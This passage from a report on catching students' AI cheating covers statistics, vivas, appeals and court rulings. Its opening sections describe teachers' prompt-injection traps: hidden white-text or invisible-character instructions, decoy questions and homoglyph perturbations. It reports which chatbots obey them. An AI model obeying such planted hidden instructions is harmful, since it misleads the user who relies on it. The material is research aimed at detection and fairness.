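By the end of July 2026, the researchers had given each of 13 models or groups of models four assignments, three times each. Several, including Gemini and Grok 4 Fast, produced the code every time. Six never did, among them the latest GPT-5 models, apparently because ChatGPT removes the characters before the model receives the text. This version of the trick therefore fails on the chatbot that students are most likely to use. The same filtering should not affect white text, which consists of ordinary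 letters once copied.

Follow-up tests in early August found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 still followed the hidden instructions, while GPT-5.6 Sol produced nothing. Claude Opus 5 replied that the message contained hidden instructions, summarised them and said it hadn't followed them. A chatbot may therefore reveal a teacher's secret instruction to the class. Because the results depend so much on the model, teachers need to test hidden instructions just before they set the assignment.

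The researchers didn't test the tool on students. They recommend telling students in the syllabus that their work may be checked, and treating the code as a reason to talk to the student. They also accept that the signal may not work in a class that knows what to look for.

### Decoy questions

*DoPE* (Shekhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) hides a whole alternative question in the exam file. Students see the original on the page, but software that extracts the text gets a decoy with a different answer. If a student's answers repeatedly match the decoys, the system flags the exam. The researchers tested this on 1,826 simulated exams with two OpenAI models and two Claude models. The system detected 91.4% of the AI-completed exams, with a false-positive rate of 8.7%.

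That false-positive rate is high. If AI had completed 100 of 1,000 exams, the system would flag 91 of those and 78 of the 900 honest ones, so nearly half the flags would be wrong. The scoring may also confuse weak students with dishonest ones. On a true-or-false question, the decoy reverses the right answer, so an honest student who gets it wrong matches the decoy perfectly. The paper recommends that a person review every flag, which it estimates would take a few minutes each.

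### Altering a question so that AI misreads it

A teacher can also change a question so that AI gets it wrong. This discourages students from using AI but does not identify those who do. Salim, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Impeding LLM-assisted Cheating in Introductory Programming Assignments via Adversarial Perturbation*, altered programming assignments at the University of Arizona. They swapped words for synonyms, replaced letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, and removed words or sentences.

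Thirty undergraduates who had already taken the courses then used ChatGPT, almost all with GPT-3.5, to solve some of the assignments. The alterations together reduced the average correctness score by 77%. Their effect depended partly on whether students noticed them. Deleting whole sentences was among the most effective changes in the researchers' own tests, but it can also remove information that honest students need.

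Newer models repair much of this damage. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) scrambled large parts of a well-known question. ChatGPT and Gemini still answered it, probably because they had learned the original from textbooks. The researchers then exploited that familiarity with a classic puzzle that starts with an 8-gallon jug of water. They changed the 8 to a character that looks like a 6, and Gemini solved the textbook puzzle instead of the one on the page.

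With changes like this, the researchers eventually misled both chatbots on all 69 questions they tried. It took an average of 1.5 attempts for ChatGPT and 1.7 for Gemini, though one question needed 12. But they counted attempts only until a chatbot went wrong, which doesn't show how often the same altered question would produce a wrong answer for the next student. Some of the mistakes were also minor. When one question asked about the product of 7*x* and *y*, ChatGPT proved the result for *x* and *y*. The proof is nearly the same, so a marker might give it most of the marks.

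### Screen readers, trust and entrapment

A screen reader, which reads a page aloud to people who can't see it, works from the text in the file, so it may read out an instruction hidden in white text as part of the question. A blind student who followed an instruction to mention Madagascar would then appear to have cheated. The screen reader may also read look-alike characters as nonsense or skip them. Shekhar and colleagues say they designed their system not to interfere with screen readers, but they report no test of this, and the other experiments didn't include screen-reader users either.

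White text can also become visible in dark mode or when a student highlights the page. Students who see it may reasonably think it is part of the assignment. Adding "ignore this if you are human" reduces that risk but reveals the trap. A safer approach is to abandon the trap and give every student a clean copy.

Even teachers who use these methods can be uneasy about them. In *Bringing the Inter- Back to Inter- Work in the Age of AI*, Tassoni (2025) is "not proud to admit" having put Trojan horses in the guidelines for an online writing course. Students need to trust an assignment's instructions. Once they know that one question contained a trap, they may waste time searching the next for another.

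Calling this entrapment is only partly fair, because entrapment usually means persuading someone to do wrong, and white text doesn't persuade anyone to paste a question into ChatGPT. The complaint is stronger if students may use AI to explain or translate questions, because the trap then interferes with permitted help. It is stronger still when the question itself is altered, because that can give students false information about the task.

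### Comparing the methods

Blank cells mean that no suitable measurement seems to exist.

| Method | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Marker time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary marking (Scarfe and colleagues) | 6% | | |
| Lecturers asked to judge (Ramos) | 57% | 36% | |
| One reader with little AI experience (Russell and colleagues) | 57% | about 50% | 4–8 minutes per text |
| One frequent AI user (Russell and colleagues) | 59–97% | 1–12% | 4–8 minutes per text |
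| Majority vote of five frequent users (Russell and colleagues) | 99% | 0% | 20–40 minutes per text |
| Version histories and replays | | | |
| Typing logs, on coursework | | | |
| Research notes and staged drafts | | | |
| White-text instruction (Teague) | at most 70% | | |
| Invisible characters (Aiersilan and colleagues) | 0–100%, depending on the model | | |
| Decoy questions (Shekhar and colleagues) | 91% | 9% | a few minutes per flag |
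| Altered question text | | | |

The reading times for Russell's study are calculated from its pay of $2 a text, which worked out at $15 to $30 an hour. The rates in the table aren't directly comparable, since the panel of five read journalism, the lecturers read academic prose, and no students took the decoy exams. The panel's false-positive rate was 0% on 150 human articles, but its true rate could still be 2%.

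A panel of five would need 40 to 80 hours to read 120 essays, and would still give only an opinion about who wrote them. Five-minute vivas with the same 120 students would take ten hours, and the marker would learn how well each student understood their work.

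## Deciding whether a particular student used AI

A detector score, an invented source or an odd draft history gives a marker a reason to look at an essay again. Before penalising the student, the university has to decide how likely it is that the student broke a rule, and how sure it needs to be.

### What a flag proves

Suppose a department runs 1,000 essays through a detector that catches 90% of AI-written work. The table shows how many of the essays it flags are actually AI-written in three situations.

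| AI-written essays | False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 180 | 8 | 96% |
| 2% | 1% | 18 | about 10 | 65% |
| 20% | 10% | 180 | 80 | 69% |

The first two rows differ only in the base rate. The third row has a 10% false-positive rate, which is far higher than the best detectors' rate on long essays but lower than the rate for lecturers who judged thesis excerpts by eye.

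A panel rarely knows which row describes its own class, so it can't tell a student that a flag is 96% certain.

At a 1% false-positive rate, a student who submits 40 honest pieces of work has a 33% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99⁴⁰), if the errors are independent. If the errors depend on writing style instead, a second flag against the same student is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Adding a second piece of evidence

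In the third row, the odds that a flagged essay is AI-written are 180 to 80, or 2.25 to 1. Say the department holds a viva with every flagged student, and 60% of those who used AI can't explain their own argument, compared with 12% of those who didn't. A student who used AI is then five times as likely to fail to explain the argument, so that failure multiplies the odds by five, to 11.25 to 1, and raises the probability that the student used AI from 69% to about 92%.

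With these figures, a good viva lowers the probability that the student used AI to about 51%, so examiners who hold a viva have to be willing to drop the case afterwards.

Multiplying the odds like this works only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. Suppose that, instead of a viva, the department uses a second detector with the same error rates as the first. If its errors were independent, it would flag only 8 of the 80 honest essays that the first detector wrongly flagged, and two flags would be right 95% of the time. But both detectors may react to the same plain vocabulary. If the second one flags 60 of those 80 essays, two flags are right only 73% of the time.

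| What the university treats as proof | AI users found, out of 200 | Honest students found, out of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| One flag | 180 | 80 |
| Flags from two similar detectors | 162 | 60 |
| A flag and a poor viva | 108 | about 10 |

A viva can wrongly cast suspicion on the same students as a detector. A student working in a second language may write in simple phrases that a detector flags, then struggle to answer quick questions aloud.

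### How sure the university has to be

In England and Wales, the usual standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, which means the university has to show that misconduct is more likely than not. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) reviews students' complaints about universities there. Its *Encourage students to ask for help when they need it* says that the university has to prove its case, and the student doesn't have to disprove it. Dutch universities have to establish fraud beyond reasonable doubt.

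The right standard of proof depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a wrongful finding is *c* times as bad as letting a guilty student off, a finding is justified only when the probability that the student used AI exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). This threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 90% if a wrongful finding is nine times as bad.

With a 50% threshold, a flag in the third row would be enough by itself, and the university would punish 80 honest students along with 180 who used AI. The 69% also depends partly on how many classmates used AI, which is a poor reason to punish anyone. Ofqual tells exam boards to use detection tools as sources of evidence and not to decide a case on them alone.

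### The procedure, and what goes wrong

The marker first saves the submitted file, the assignment sheet and any detector report, with its date and version, because running the essay through the detector again months later may give a different score. Entering a zero at this point is a mistake, since it punishes the student before anyone has asked them a question.

Next, the marker checks what the rules for that assignment allowed. Solicitors Journal's *AI in universities* notes that one university may praise students for using ChatGPT for ideas while another may penalise them. If the rules didn't cover the kind of help the student probably had, the marker usually has no case to pursue.

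The university then gathers different kinds of evidence, which is pointless if one item decides the case. The University of Adelaide's *Student case studies around AI* describes an Academic English course in which an AI score between 21% and 40% is enough on its own to trigger a mild consequence, an offer to resubmit. Frank, a second-language student, scored 36%.

Better evidence, such as fake references, can also mislead. *AI and academic misconduct*, a set of case summaries from the OIA, describes a university that treated fake references in a postgraduate's essay as a strong sign of AI. The student supplied earlier drafts and the sources they had meant to cite, but the university didn't explain why it found these unconvincing. It agreed to reconsider after the OIA raised concerns.

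Before any meeting, the university tells the student in writing which rule they may have broken and why it thinks so. The OIA's *Casework Note* says universities should also share all relevant evidence, including detector reports. In one case, the OIA found that a panel had compared an autistic student's essay with earlier work without showing the student that work, so the student couldn't comment on the differences. When the university reconsidered the case, it decided there had been no misconduct. The OIA also warns against changing the accusation midway without giving the student a chance to respond.

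The next step is a viva. Examiners should tell the student that it will cover the content of the work, and hold it soon, because honest students forget what they wrote. If a delay raised the share of honest students who do badly from 12% to 40%, a poor viva would be only 1.5 times as likely from a student who used AI as from one who didn't. It would then raise the probability that the student used AI from 69% to 77%, instead of to 92%.

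In a case before Maastricht University's appeals board, a student objected that her interview took place more than a month after she wrote the work. The examiners said she couldn't explain key concepts, and that her written language was far better than her spoken language. The difference in language is weak evidence, because a writer has time to look up words and correct mistakes.

Accurate records of a viva also matter. One university told the OIA that a student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the transcript showed that the student had mentioned only using Google to find synonyms.

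A viva doesn't show who wrote the essay, so the panel also needs to hear how the student did the work. It can invite the student to provide notes and drafts, but not having kept any doesn't show guilt. Bergin (2025), in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, reports that Australian Catholic University asked students for their internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended. A clean search history wouldn't prove much, since a student can use AI on another device. At this stage the panel should also consider whether a disability or writing in a second language explains the student's style, and whether the student misunderstood the rules.

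The panel then decides whether the evidence meets the standard, gives its reasons and explains why a lighter penalty wouldn't be enough. Many panels consist mainly of academics with no legal training. In a survey of lawyers described in Times Higher Education's *UK universities' academic misconduct procedures are not fair*, 75% thought panels didn't understand the burden and standard of proof well. Lawyers mostly see disputed cases, so they may have too low an opinion of panels. But according to Advance HE, the OIA has also recommended training staff to test evidence and apply standards of proof.

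Finally, someone who took no part in the decision should hear any appeal and respond to the student's arguments. Appeals sometimes succeed. Wallace (2026) reports in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* that a University of Houston-Downtown student overturned an F given for alleged AI use.

### Two complaints with opposite results

Two of the OIA's case summaries show how much the handling of a case matters. In the first, from the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), Turnitin flagged an international student's coursework and the university held a viva. The university decided that the student didn't understand the work well and hadn't shown that they wrote it. The student got zero and had to resubmit. They appealed, saying the viva had come too long after submission and they had thought Grammarly was allowed because English wasn't their first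 language. The university replied only that the grounds for appeal "had not been met".

The OIA upheld the complaint. The university had shared none of its evidence before the viva, hadn't asked how the student did the work and had relied on the viva alone. It had also skipped the step in its own procedure that gave students a chance to respond in writing or in person. The OIA recommended that the university consider the case afresh.

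The other student admitted in a viva to using AI to help write their dissertation. They hadn't referenced it or mentioned it on the declaration form, and the university gave them zero. The OIA rejected this complaint because the panel had considered the admission, the draft notes and the student's written and spoken responses. The university's policy was also clear, and the student knew about it from a previous misconduct case.

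The admission made the second case much easier to decide, so it doesn't show how much evidence is enough when a student denies using AI. The student complained of getting no credit for honesty. The penalty may have been fair, but other students who hear about it have a reason to deny everything, which is a problem for a system that depends on confessions. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), based on the procedures of all 140 UK universities, found that universities increasingly rely on declarations, vivas and admissions, with fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect.

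### Newby v Adelphi

In January 2026, a New York trial court overturned Adelphi University's finding against Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*). According to the judge, Turnitin's detector had scored Newby's essay at 100%, and a professor gave it zero, then met him three days later to ask whether he had used AI. Newby denied that AI wrote the essay, and his parents ran it through two other detectors, which gave a 0% chance of AI writing.

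Adelphi's academic integrity officer recorded a violation and told Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop. The professor then emailed Newby to say he had expected the officer's team to make its own decision. He suggested that Newby remind them that he disagreed and that the essay "was not written with AI". Newby appealed to the same officer, who turned him down.

Marber ruled that the email undermined the professor's report, on which the whole case rested. She also found that Adelphi had broken its own rules by not letting Newby have an adviser and not considering the results from the other detectors. Having the same officer decide the case and the appeal made the right to appeal meaningless. She annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from his record.

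Marber did not decide whether Orion Newby had used AI, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found he had not. New York courts give private universities broad discretion, so she asked only whether Adelphi had a rational basis for its decision and had followed its own rules. She didn't rule on the accuracy of Turnitin's detector either. Adelphi might have won if it had considered the parents' results and explained why it gave them little weight.

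The case was decided mainly on procedure. The email was the main point about evidence, but the professor may only have been telling Newby how to state his own position.

### Rulings in the Netherlands and Dubai

Three rulings in summer 2026 by the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest court for education cases, depended much more on evidence. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) describes the first. A marketing student at Groningen submitted a thesis with AI errors in its reference list. He said he had written the list himself and then asked ChatGPT to reorganise it, and he had an earlier version without the errors. The university still found fraud, partly because the thesis cited three sources that weren't in the list, which the university believed were invented.

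Erasmus Magazine's *AI in thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court* describes a case in which a judge searched for three sources from a student's thesis and found a suitable match for each. He cleared the student of fraud and ruled that the university should have checked the sources. According to the article, not every AI error is fraud, and this one called for a lower mark.

A Rotterdam student lost her case because she had used AI to compile whole reference lists. Her course allowed AI only if students declared their prompts and what they had used from the replies. She had submitted no declaration for one assignment and an incomplete one for another. Nobody disputed that she had used AI, so the case depended on the rules.

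The third student, at Maastricht, denied using AI. Her literature reviews contained wrong years, titles and page numbers, which she blamed on a poor internet connection, incomplete notes and conditions including dyslexia. She gave the court her notes, but the judge couldn't find the errors in them. He had no conclusive evidence of AI use but decided that fraud was the best explanation.

This ruling is harder to defend because the best available explanation can still leave reasonable doubt, especially when a student has a condition that makes reading and writing difficult. It also comes close to requiring her to prove her innocence. But the university could ask her about specific errors, which a detector score wouldn't have allowed.

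In October 2026, a Dubai court upheld the dismissal of a master's student for using AI in a thesis. Ali reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme* that the court cited fabricated references. As at Maastricht, the evidence included faults that anyone could check.

### How many cases universities prove

UK universities proved almost 7,000 cases of cheating with AI in 2023–24, according to a survey by *The Guardian*, copied in News Sniffer's *Revealed*. That was 5.1 cases per 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before, and early figures suggested about 7.5 for 2024–25. If about 6% of UK students cheated, the rate the large US survey implies for spring 2024, universities proved roughly one case for every 12 students who cheated. This rough comparison suggests that universities never prove a case against most students who cheat with AI.

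The share of cases that universities uphold varies, partly because they count different things. Imperial College London's *Academic misconduct cases involving the use of AI* lists 14 cases for 2024–25, 12 of which the university found proven. Penalties ranged from an informal reprimand to expulsion. ACU dismissed about a quarter of all its misconduct referrals in 2024, and at Washington State a third of the AI cases before hearing boards failed. Imperial's rate may be higher because weak cases never reached its central process.

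A university's figures can also omit cases. Davey (2026) reports in *No AI-related misconduct referrals since 2023/24* that Durham University's central discipline committee has received no AI cases since 2023/24. But the university uses no detectors, and its departments may have dealt with cases themselves.

The number of AI cases reaching the OIA is small but growing, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. In the five AI cases it has published, three students won at least in part, one settled and one lost. Only 20% of all complaints the OIA closed in 2025 ended in the student's favour, but the five cases aren't a fair sample because the OIA published them to teach universities.

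No university seems to have published figures comparing the share of AI cases it upholds against international or disabled students with the share it upholds against other students. Two of the five OIA cases involve international students and one involves an autistic student. These cases are a reason to collect the figures, but they are weak evidence of how often such students face wrongful findings.

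### What a wrongful accusation costs

An accusation can seriously harm a student even if the university later clears them. Bergin describes Madeleine, a nursing student accused by ACU during her final-year placement. The university took six months to clear her, and in the meantime her transcript was marked "results withheld". She believes this was part of the reason she missed out on a graduate job.

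Internal documents seen by Australia's ABC recorded nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases at Australian Catholic University in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university says the figures are substantially overstated, but admits that investigations weren't always as quick as they should have been. After a detector highlighted 84% of a paramedic student's essay there as AI-written, he asked for more evidence, and the university sent him another copy of the essay without the highlighting.

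Newby's formal penalty was only a workshop, but a second finding could have led to expulsion. His family told Newsday they had spent a six-figure sum on legal costs. Most students couldn't afford that, so the few cases that reach court are a poor guide to how many students have good grounds to complain.

### Pursuing a case or marking the work

The marker can also grade the work on its merits, deducting marks for faults such as invented sources without deciding who wrote it. This takes no investigation and can't produce a wrongful finding of misconduct, as long as the marker would deduct the same marks from any student. Deducting extra marks because the prose sounds like ChatGPT would punish the student for suspected misconduct without a hearing.

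Marking work on its merits works much less well when the AI's answer is good. A student who submits an excellent essay written by ChatGPT gets an excellent mark, and classmates who wrote their own may be worse off. If teachers never pursue cases, students will learn that breaking the rule has no consequences.

Pursuing every suspicion is worse, though, because weak cases take time from strong ones. ACU blamed some of its delays on the number of referrals and a staff shortage. Ofqual warns that moderators who focus too much on AI may neglect the rest of their work.

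A case is worth pursuing when the rule was clear, the suspected help replaced work the assessment was meant to measure, and there is specific evidence besides a detector score. For a minor or first offence, the OIA favours teaching students what the rules allow over punishing them. If a detector score is the only evidence, it is better to mark the work as it stands and change the assessment before the next class takes it.

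Some skills are so important that the university needs to know whether a student has them. If a nursing student's take-home dose calculations look AI-written, for example, the university can test in half an hour, under supervision, whether the student can calculate a dose. Its rules should allow for such a test from the start, so that staff can ask a student to take it without accusing them of misconduct.
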